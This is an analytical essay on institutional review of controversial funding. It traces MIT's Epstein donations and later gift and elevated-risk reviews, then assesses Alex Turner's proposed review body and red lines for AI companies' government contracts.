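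Senior officials did review the next gift. In May 2013 Epstein sent $100,000 for Ito to use as he liked, and the official who recorded gifts alerted Jeffrey Newton, the head of fundraising. Newton consulted the general counsel, Gregory Morgan, and the treasurer, Israel Ruiz, and wrote that this was "proof, perhaps, that our system works". Newton first decided to return the money, but Ito objected that a much larger gift might follow. The three officials then agreed to keep the $100,000 and accept more, provided Epstein's gifts were anonymous and unpublicised, relatively small, and unrestricted.

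Those conditions were soon broken. Epstein advertised his support for MIT on his websites and in press releases. By December 2014 Ruiz was willing to accept gifts of up to $10 million, though Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at once. Most of the money Epstein gave the Media Lab supported two particular researchers, one of whom the lab hired largely because Epstein subsidised the cost. MIT complained to Epstein about false claims in his press releases but did not reconsider the arrangement.

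MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so the three officials had not broken one. Braceras and colleagues found that they had acted in good faith and without personal gain, but had made serious errors of judgment. The university's Gift Policy Committee had considered draft policies in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but Morgan said its members could never agree. Adopting one of the early drafts might not have changed the result. The drafts called for considering a donor's background and the risk to MIT's reputation, without specific rules on when to refuse, and the officials already knew about the donor's conviction and had discussed that risk. They had not properly considered the effect on people at MIT, especially survivors of sexual abuse.

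Changing who supervised gift acceptance didn't end MIT's arrangement with Epstein either. Until July 2015, the official responsible for accepting gifts reported to the head of fundraising. MIT then moved the job to the treasurer's office, apparently because of that conflict of interest, but the treasurer, Ruiz, had helped set up the arrangement.

### Why the anonymity mattered

MIT imposed anonymity on Epstein's donations. Donors often ask for anonymity, but no one the investigators asked could recall another example of MIT imposing it. MIT officials wanted to stop Epstein from using the university to improve his reputation, and to protect MIT's own. Staff relabelled his post-conviction donations as anonymous in the database. The Executive Committee of MIT's governing board concluded that, as a result, only a few people could see how much he had given.

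Secrecy made it harder for newcomers to challenge the decision. When Julie Lucas took over fundraising in November 2014, she inherited a verbal understanding between Newton and Ito and had to ask colleagues about it. The investigators concluded that Reif had not approved the gifts or known of them at the time. He had written "Epstein – Joi Ito" on a meeting agenda in April 2015 but could not recall why.

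Epstein visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017. Many people at the Media Lab knew about the visits, but the investigators found no evidence that the central administration did. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the lab, urged Ito in 2013 to break off the relationship. Others in the lab and the administration warned about the donations, and the board's committee found that their superiors ignored the warnings until late 2017.

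Some people who advised Ito argued that society is better off when money from bad sources goes to good uses. That is a reasonable argument for accepting such a gift, but it does not justify hiding the gift from colleagues who might object.

Ito resigned in September 2019, and MIT News reported that Reif placed Lloyd on paid leave when the investigators' report came out.

### The gift rules that followed

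In 2019 MIT set up an interim committee of three senior officials to review large gifts, and asked two other committees to propose permanent rules. Those two committees' final reports came out in January 2021, according to *Ad hoc faculty committees formed in response to MIT’s Epstein ties* (2021) in the student newspaper The Tech.

MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021) sets out the criteria as two lists of questions, one for individuals and one for organisations, including governments. "Red light" questions cover gross human rights violations, harm to US national security, breaches of law and limits on academic freedom. "Yellow light" questions, such as whether an MIT representative would be willing to defend the gift in public, require more judgement.

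If the officials had applied the individual list to Epstein's $100,000 in 2013, his felony conviction would have given the gift a red light, or a yellow light if there were mitigating circumstances. An official who wanted to help Ito might have argued that Epstein had served his sentence. But the yellow-light questions also ask whether the official would let the donor meet students and would publicly disclose taking the money, and officials who had made secrecy a condition could hardly have said they would disclose it.

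The ad hoc committees wanted more faculty control than MIT adopted. *The Ad Hoc Committees on Principles and Processes* (Fisher and Suri, 2020) recommended a Gift Acceptance Committee of 18 members, half of them faculty and some of them students. A red light would stop a gift unless the committee allowed it on appeal. The committee would record its recommendations, including minority opinions, as precedents.

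MIT tried a smaller version for six months in 2021. Two professors joined the interim committee, which reviewed about 150 gifts, while a group of senior staff reviewed nearly 600 smaller ones. Reif reported in *Future of gift acceptance* that members valued the professors' contribution but saw no need to keep the lower thresholds that had brought the committee so many cases. The permanent committee has four administrators and two professors. It advises the provost, who chairs it, and keeps a permanent record of each decision and the reasons for it. The head of fundraising is an adviser, not a member. The provost reports each year to the faculty and the governing board, so they can ask questions about gifts, whereas almost nobody at MIT knew to ask about Epstein.

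MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that only authorised signatories may sign gift documents. MIT generally lets donors keep their names from the public only if it knows who they are.

### The elevated-risk review

In April 2019, Maria Zuber, then vice president for research, and Richard Lester, then associate provost for international activities, announced a stricter review of foreign projects, according to The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals* (2019). The review applies to contractual projects that have funding or partners from China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Saudi Arabia, or that involve work there. MIT's *Elevated-risk project review process* says that the Gift Acceptance Committee can refer gifts from these countries for review. Staff can also refer other projects that concern them, such as work with foreign defence agencies.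 Informal collaboration is exempt.

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| International Coordinating Committee | Professional staff in areas such as law, finance and export control | Investigates the partner, suggests changes, and recommends approval or referral |
| International Advisory Committee | Led by faculty | Advises on whether a small number of selected projects serve MIT's academic mission |
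| Senior Risk Group | Vice provost for international activities, vice president for research, general counsel | Approves a referred project with a plan for managing the risks, or stops it |

The vice provost for international activities has a lot of influence over this process. The vice provost receives the staff's recommendation, helps choose which projects the faculty committee sees, and is one of the three people who decide the hardest cases. MIT's diagram of the stages, *Elevated-risk review process* (2024), also includes the president and provost.

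Reviewers consider the following risks:

- A foreign partner might use MIT's discoveries or knowledge against US national security.
- The results might help a government violate people's rights, or the project might indirectly legitimise its violations.
- The project might help foreign companies at the expense of American ones.
- It might conflict with MIT's values or give outsiders undue influence over research and teaching.
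- It might create problems with intellectual property, export controls, data security or MIT's reputation.

They also weigh what MIT would lose by refusing. This makes the assessment fairer, but it gives a reviewer a respectable reason to approve a large and doubtful grant.

MIT announced one result along with the review. It would not accept new work from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE or renew existing work with them, because of federal investigations into sanctions violations, the South China Morning Post reported. MIT's description of the process does not give the number of projects that reviewers have approved, changed or stopped.

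Critics have also accused MIT of acting too slowly. After Russia invaded Ukraine, an opinion article in Fortune (2022) argued that a Russian research partnership backed by the businessman Viktor Vekselberg had gone "unscrutinized for far too long". Russia had been on the review's list for almost three years by then.

### Delay, vagueness and academic freedom

Hong Kong Polytechnic University, an MIT partner, complained to the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the new measures might prolong approvals. MIT presents the staff review as help for researchers as well as a check on them. Staff suggest ways to reduce the risks, the researcher decides what to change, and staff may help negotiate the contract. This should save some projects that a yes-or-no review would reject, though each round of changes takes time.

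When the gift committees began, MIT News reported that reviewing a gift late can waste months of work, but starting the review before anyone understands the gift's purpose can discourage donors.

Lester had already addressed the worry about academic freedom in *Review and Reassessment of MIT's Relationships with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2019), which advised Reif on the university's Saudi ties and summarised comments from the MIT community. He called faculty freedom to pursue research without interference one of MIT's most fundamental principles (quoted in *Hampshire College won't admit additional students*, 2019). He thought administrators should need very strong reasons to end a project that faculty had started. New Saudi relationships and renewals would go to the faculty-led committee.

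The criteria are vague in places. A professor planning a joint robotics project could not easily work out whether it would "indirectly legitimize" a government's abuses. MIT's *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) lists questions for reviewers on each kind of risk, but the published criteria include no threshold for refusal. In a presentation on the process, MIT (2024) said it should be intelligible inside and outside the university, and credible to outsiders, "especially in DC". Officials in Washington could find the process credible even if professors could not tell how the criteria apply to their projects. MIT did clarify at least one of its gift questions, rewriting the red-light question about felonies after the 2021 trial to make it more concrete.

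### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt MIT's signing rule with little change. It would name a few people outside the sales team who may sign contracts, grants, compute agreements and amendments, and tell customers that no other signature is valid. It should also keep those people out of negotiations, which RAS does not always do.

The rule would be harder to enforce against a chief executive. Ito ran only one laboratory, yet three senior officials kept money that one of them had been ready to return. Anthropic's chief executive negotiated with the Pentagon himself, and an employee with signing authority would find it hard to refuse a deal he wanted. That employee would need the right to take the matter to the board.

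Written criteria would also suit an AI company, though MIT's choice of countries would not. The elevated-risk review can cover foreign defence agencies, but its published triggers don't include an ordinary Pentagon contract, and a test based only on harm to US national security would seldom count against one. The gift guidelines for organisations are a better model because they apply to any government and cover both the partner's conduct and the work itself. A company might have good reasons not to disclose a classified contract, so it would need a director or outside auditor with clearance to read the terms. It could also record the reasons for its decisions for later reviewers, as Google does with its precedents.

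Annual disclosure would take little effort and could reveal that an executive owns part of a customer or supplier. A company could also adapt MIT's ban on negotiating for both sides and apply it to executives who serve part-time in the Army. Neither rule would address the company's own interest in making the sale.

Other safeguards depend on MIT being a university. Its researchers normally publish their work, and it treats a limit on academic freedom as grounds for refusing money. A company that sells models for classified networks cannot apply that test without giving up that business. Tenured professors can oppose the administration with little risk to their jobs, whereas Google and Microsoft have dismissed employees after protests over the companies' work with Israel. A company could give staff seats on its review committee and protect them from dismissal, but management could later withdraw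 that protection unless a binding agreement guaranteed it.

Federal grants come with disclosure rules, and a university that ignores them puts its research funding at risk. Administrators therefore have a reason to enforce the rules even against a professor who brings in a lot of money. Most such terms are negotiable in the Pentagon's prototype agreements, and a developer that writes its own disclosure rules can waive them when a deal is urgent.

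## A proposed review body for government AI contracts

In early 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, designed a review body for Google in which senior staff would check government contracts against two red lines before the company signed them. Unlike MIT's central offices, which can turn down outside money, the body could have turned down almost nothing. Turner also wanted Google's AI employees to learn how often executives overruled the reviewers. Google did not adopt the plan. After resigning, Turner published a generic version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, for any company that sells both AI and cloud services.

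Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that his campaign first aimed to stop Google from selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had shot two people dead in January. He widened its aim as the Pentagon pressed AI suppliers for unrestricted terms. He wrote the 25-page framework in his own time, with a language model's help on the legal wording. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on drafts, and one, whom he does not name, called the framework "actually pretty good".

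### The two red lines

Under Standard 1, the company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. Google's April terms use similar words without defining them. Turner requires that person to be identifiable and legally accountable, and to form an independent judgement about the target, the risk to noncombatants and the law of armed conflict. Turner also requires someone to name the commander responsible for the whole system.

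A person who merely clicks "approve" does not count. An officer who had to approve 300 targets in an hour would have twelve seconds for each, and the reviewers would probably reject the system. Turner wants reviewers to judge each case by the number of recommendations per person, the time for each decision and the quality of the information, and he sets no numerical limit.

Standard 1 covers force used by police as well as armies, including force that causes pain but does not kill. It applies even if the company's model is only one component in a targeting system. The company cannot plead ignorance if it had reason to ask questions and did not. Turner excludes defences against missiles or drones already in flight, logistics, research without live targets, and cyber operations that affect only data and networks.

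Standard 2 bars the company's AI from turning bulk data into profiles, risk scores or predictions about people not already identified as subjects of investigation. The agency needs facts about the particular person, and having a certain nationality or appearing in a dataset is not enough. Turner calls this profiling rather than surveillance because "surveillance" refers to collecting data, and he worries more about what a model can infer from data the government already holds.

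A federal judge must have issued or approved legal process for each individual who is on US soil, or who is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere. The rules are looser for other people abroad. In a war zone, a model may help the military identify unknown people, but any later use of force falls under Standard 1. Turner gave foreigners more protection here than in the staff petition he wrote in February to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He had asked only for limits on surveillance of Americans, to improve the petition's chances, and he came to regret conceding so much before negotiations began.

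These definitions would settle the hard case from OpenAI's contract, the search of purchased location data for visitors to a Tulsa mosque. Turner counts purchased records as bulk data and treats any list of identified people as individual profiling. The query breaks Standard 2 because no judge has approved it for the people on the list. A government lawyer could not change that result by arguing about what "surveillance" means.

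A much looser exemption in Standard 2 covers "overt, publicly acknowledged" analysis done for purposes other than intelligence. An immigration agency could announce a programme that scores every visa holder for enforcement, call it administration, and claim the exemption.

Turner also limits where the models may run. If a contract involves either standard, the company must host the model in its own cloud, or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection that lets it monitor and suspend the service. The company may supply only narrow models to isolated networks, for tasks such as translation, and only after researchers have removed abilities that would help with targeting or profiling. A determined customer might restore those abilities, so Turner asks only that doing so not be worthwhile.

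### The body and its rules

The chief scientist would consult other executives and then appoint seven senior employees to the Defense AI Review Body. At least four would come from AI research or development and two from the teams that sell to the public sector, which at Google means Cloud. The seventh would be someone from outside AI engineering, such as a human rights specialist or an expert on the law of war.

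| Provision | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Two of seven seats for Cloud | Reviewers need to understand defence deals, and Cloud might fight a body that excluded it |
| Recusal only from deals that a member's own team or reporting chain originated, negotiated or mainly manages | Negotiators should not judge their own work, but a wider ban would leave Cloud's seats empty |
| Ten business days for a review before signature | Sales staff fear losing deals through delay |
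| A company lawyer at every meeting, to make deliberations legally privileged | A written warning about a contract could become evidence in a lawsuit |
| Annual report to AI employees, with the number of overruled findings | Executives could otherwise ignore an adviser at no cost |
| 30 days' notice before the company changes or abolishes the body, with disclosure of unresolved findings | Turner thinks Google quietly gutted its 2018 principles |
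| A fifth of members' working time, at least four full-time staff and a protected budget | A company can weaken a committee by starving it |
| Referral to Alphabet's board by a large majority | The chief executive may be the person who wants the deal |

Turner included the last provision so that he could bargain it away. He expected his opponents to object to something and wanted it to be something he could do without. He refers to several such provisions but names only this one.

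The body would review contracts with defence, intelligence, police, immigration and border agencies at home and abroad, including city police departments. The version Turner showed to senior colleagues covered only the "Fourteen Eyes", a group of countries that share intelligence. The body would also review sales made through another contractor, such as Palantir, through which Claude reached the Pentagon.

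If a research member thinks a deal might involve either standard, the body reviews it before it is signed. Other deals within its remit can go ahead, and the body looks at them within 15 business days. Any two members can reopen an active contract when they receive new information.

A review ends in one of three findings: compliant, requiring modification, or non-compliant. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive can override a finding of non-compliance, but that makes the body weaker than central review. However, nobody may weaken the monitoring, classifiers or suspension controls on a covered deployment without the body's consent, because every other check depends on them.

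Employees assigned to a deployment also have the right to ask for its status, and the company may not force them to keep working on it if executives have overruled the reviewers.

### Google's April agreement, step by step

Suppose Google had adopted the framework by March 2026 and then negotiated the same amendment to provide its Gemini models to the Pentagon on classified networks.

1. *Intake.* The Pentagon is a covered customer, and the military uses these networks for weapons targeting, so a research member sends the deal for review before signature. Cloud might object that an amendment is not a new contract, a point Turner does not address. Two members could then open a review of the existing contract.
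2. *Papers.* Because the terms allow any lawful purpose, Google must ask for the legal memoranda on the intended uses and the Pentagon's legal review of any weapons involved. The ten days start only when the body confirms that it has everything it needs. For a signature on 27 April, that means 13 April. Turner describes delays as "capped" at ten days, but his text lets the body add ten more, which would move the date back to 30 March. If the Pentagon withheld the memoranda, the clock might never start.
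3. *Assessment.* Two or three members with security clearances study the classified details and give the others an unclassified summary. The reported terms do badly, since they give Google no binding limits, no veto and no firm control over its own filters. If the servers have no connection to Google, as Turner guesses, a general-purpose Gemini should not be there at all.
4. *Vote.* The members decide whether the amendment complies with each standard.
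5. *Reply.* A finding of non-compliance reaches the chief scientist within two business days. The chief scientist then has two more to go ahead or pass the matter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. One clause forbids signature until one of them has sought changes or explained the decision in writing, but another allows 30 days for the explanation. A company in a hurry would prefer the second.
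6. *Record.* If a majority of the body still disagrees after reading the explanation, the annual report records the override, the level of the executive responsible and the continuing disagreement.

The fourth step depends on whether the two Cloud members take part. If their teams negotiated the amendment, both must stand aside, which leaves five members, one more than the quorum.

| Decision | Both Cloud members vote | Both stand aside |
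|---|---|---|
| Find the deal non-compliant, or maintain that finding | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5, or 4 if a majority means a majority of all seats |
| Refer a weapons finding to the board | 5 of 7 | All 5 |
| Refer a profiling finding to the board | 6 of 7, including at least one from Cloud | Impossible |

If the four researchers find the amendment non-compliant and everyone else disagrees, the finding passes by 4 to 3 with Cloud present and by 4 to 1 without it, but it does not go to the board in either case. If the seventh member joins the researchers, their five votes are enough to refer the weapons finding whether or not Cloud is present. The profiling finding needs six votes, so it is one short with Cloud present and cannot be referred with Cloud absent, because only five members remain.

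Turner uses recusal to remove votes that might protect a bad deal. But he counts the referral thresholds against all seven seats, so a recused member has the same effect as one who votes against referral. The rule on profiling would fail in just the cases where Cloud has the strongest interest. He could fix this by counting only participating members or by appointing substitutes.

Google would probably have signed the amendment anyway, but Pichai or the chief scientist would have had to give a written reason, and AI staff would have seen the override in an official report.

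### How people at Google and outside received it

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives Turner's own account of how the proposal was received inside Google. On 17 March he had lunch with Dean and suggested that Dean head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private. After a week of trying to reach other senior people through their managers, he wrote directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, on 1 April.

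Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. They did not answer at first. One of them later referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon wanted every supplier on any-lawful-use terms by 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The policy staff did not reply, and Google signed later that month. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. Four weeks is also a short time for a large company to assess a new approval process, though Google could have told him it needed more time.

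Turner had the chief scientist appoint the reviewers, which made the chief scientist the one person everyone had to trust. Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. The framework passes the chief scientist's powers to the body's chair in that case, so a working body could have survived his departure. It would have been less likely to survive a chief scientist who appointed allies as reviewers.

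Turner agrees with Hassabis that a governance board would probably fail under pressure, but replies that an executive "at the table" faces the same pressure with worse incentives, such as shares and friendships, and leaves no record that others can examine. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls the episode a "cautionary tale". It also reports that Hassabis wants a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. He may therefore object more to boards inside a company than to boards in general.

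Most readers who commented under *Why I Left Google DeepMind* praised Turner, but some disagreed about what his failure meant. One took it as a reason for pessimism about governance. Another replied that it was only a petition, and that people should invest in enforceable laws instead. A third pointed out that the framework would have turned DeepMind's stated principles into working policies, and doubted that any legal theory lets a state sue a company for changing its mind. The framework would have been stronger than a petition because it bound managers day to day, but weaker than a law because Google could have abolished it with a month's notice.

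Another reader proposed that companies agree to the government's terms and then quietly fail to deliver. Turner answered that Google had promised to adjust its safety controls on request, and he saw nobody in its leadership who would stall. A comment that DeepMind pays its staff in Google shares is more relevant to the review body's design. Turner counts five of the seven members as having no career stake in defence revenue, but any who own Google shares still gain when the company does.

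### Would the Pentagon accept such terms?

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused and that xAI would have supplied it anyway, but he says Google could then have walked away. He also thinks that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

thezvi maintains that limits on use are entirely ordinary in defence contracts. If so, the refusal reflects the Pentagon's current policy and a later administration might relent. But Turner asks for much more than a limit on use. He wants the supplier to monitor the customer, read its legal memoranda and be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. A supplier that insists on a switch like that also runs a greater risk of exclusion since the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. Turner concedes part of the problem in a footnote. The company must be able to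 suspend the service, but its executives decide whether to do so, and they may restrict particular functions if a full stop would endanger people.

The right to end a contract may also be hard to use. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post about OpenAI's agreement, quotes Tillipman as saying that a contractor usually can't terminate a contract over a government breach. The post adds that a company that terminated on those grounds and then lost in court could owe very large damages. In an other transaction agreement, the framework's sanctions would work only if Google persuaded the Pentagon to include them, and a review body cannot add them by issuing findings.

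### Secrecy and legal privilege

Reviewers cannot see what a customer does on an isolated classified network. Turner proposes that the company refuse any contract whose secrecy would prevent it from monitoring and suspending the service. This is consistent, but it would exclude much of the work the Pentagon wants done, so the Pentagon would be more likely to refuse.

He also wants a neutral third party, acceptable to both sides, to check compliance under contracts that allow any lawful use. This is probably the most practical part of his answer, since an auditor with clearance could read usage logs without showing them to Google. He does not explain how the two sides would choose this party or what would happen if they could not agree.

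The proposal is weaker on unclassified summaries. Turner regards them as the company's own documents, which the government has no authority to classify. An official might reply that even a finding of "non-compliant" reveals how the military uses the model. A member who faced a credible legal risk could stay silent, and the company would pay for an outside lawyer. The body might therefore learn little about the most important contracts, although the annual report would show how often secrecy had prevented a full review.

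The public would learn even less, because the annual report would go only to employees who work on AI and the findings themselves would stay privileged. Outsiders already struggle to learn the terms of these deals. On 2 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) had to write to companies with classified agreements to ask about their terms.

Turner favors privilege partly because company lawyers would otherwise resist a body that wrote down evidence against the company. He cites a 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib prison, though the government itself was immune. He argues that a record of careful review would help an AI company defend itself against a similar claim.

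Privilege may protect the company less than he hopes. American courts do not treat a discussion as privileged merely because a lawyer attends, so the discussions of a body that mainly applies company policy might not qualify. A company that shows a court the body's favourable findings may also have to produce related ones it would rather hide. Records of warnings that executives overruled would then help the other side. Executives would therefore have a good reason to listen to the reviewers, but also a reason not to set up the body at all.

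### Advisory boards and the power to say no

Executives can overrule Turner's body, and he relies on embarrassment to make them hesitate. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices in designing an AI company's ethics board: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs.

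Turner is unusually thorough about the body's members and resources. His choices on legal structure and binding power are weaker, because the body would belong to the company it reviews and an executive would pick its members. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, gets its money through a separate trust, and its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Executives would find it harder to ignore a similar body for contracts, but outsiders would need access to secret contract terms, and Google would have been even less likely to accept it.

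Earlier boards provide mixed evidence. Google dissolved an external AI advisory council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, when staff protested against one of its members. A 30-day notice period would have delayed the dissolution. In 2022 the police equipment maker Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of its ethics board had advised against a trial of such drones. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. An advisory board can therefore put real pressure on a company, but Axon's members resigned in public, while Turner's proposal guarantees departing members only a notice to the company's AI employees.

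The White House accord that Google and five other companies signed in September 2026 also relies on internal checks. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes it as a series of voluntary steps that largely let the companies police themselves. Neither report mentions approval of government contracts.

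A company could still choose to have the committee and the auditor examine its contract decisions. Auditors generally check whether a company follows its own controls, so the auditor could test pre-signature review only if Google made it one of those controls. The auditor could then check whether the reviewers saw every relevant contract and whether executives answered them in writing. The board committee could ask for contracts on its own initiative, but its members would need security clearances to read the classified ones.

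The framework also would not allow the accord to replace Turner's red lines. The company may retire a standard only if Congress passes binding rules with independent enforcement, and the chief scientist and five of the seven members agree that the law is at least as strong. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that outside groups hoped to add military AI safeguards to the annual defence bill.

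Local rules might cover some contracts sooner. The New York City Council, which has subpoenaed Turner, is considering a requirement for third-party approval of AI systems in the city, according to KSAT. Depending on the wording, this could require a developer to get outside approval before the city's police use its system, but a city cannot regulate a sale to the Pentagon.

### Grants, compute and ordinary cloud services

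Turner's framework covers AI that a company supplies to governments, but not general cloud infrastructure, such as storage and processing, when the company adds no AI. The review would therefore not have covered Microsoft's storage of intercepted Palestinian calls, though it probably would have covered the translation of those calls. The framework could also exclude some of the cloud services to immigration agencies that started Turner's campaign. A broader rule could cover storage and processing for the same list of agencies whenever the company has reason to suspect a prohibited use.

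Grants, compute allocations and state investment raise a different problem, because in those deals the company receives something. The two standards would rarely apply. A science agency that pays for an open model isn't choosing targets or profiling anyone, and it does not exercise the coercive authority that brings a customer within the framework's scope. Reviewers would need other questions:

- Who can cut off the computing, and at what stage of training?
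- Who has physical or legal control over the machines that hold the model's weights?
- Does the funder gain a say over research, publication or release?
- Does the same government also test or regulate the company's models?
- What must the company know about misuse before it releases a model that it cannot recall?

MIT's published questions for gifts from organisations would be a reasonable starting point for assessing the funder's conduct. The review would also have to begin earlier than Turner's, before the company applies for an allocation or signs a memorandum of understanding, because staff may soon build a project around the promised machines.

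The membership would also have to change. Turner gives researchers a majority because they gain little directly from a defence sale, but they are the people who most want more computing power. If all four research members worked on the project that would use a grant, a strict recusal rule would leave three members, one short of the quorum. A body for grants and compute would need more members who are not researchers, or substitutes from research teams that would not use the machines.
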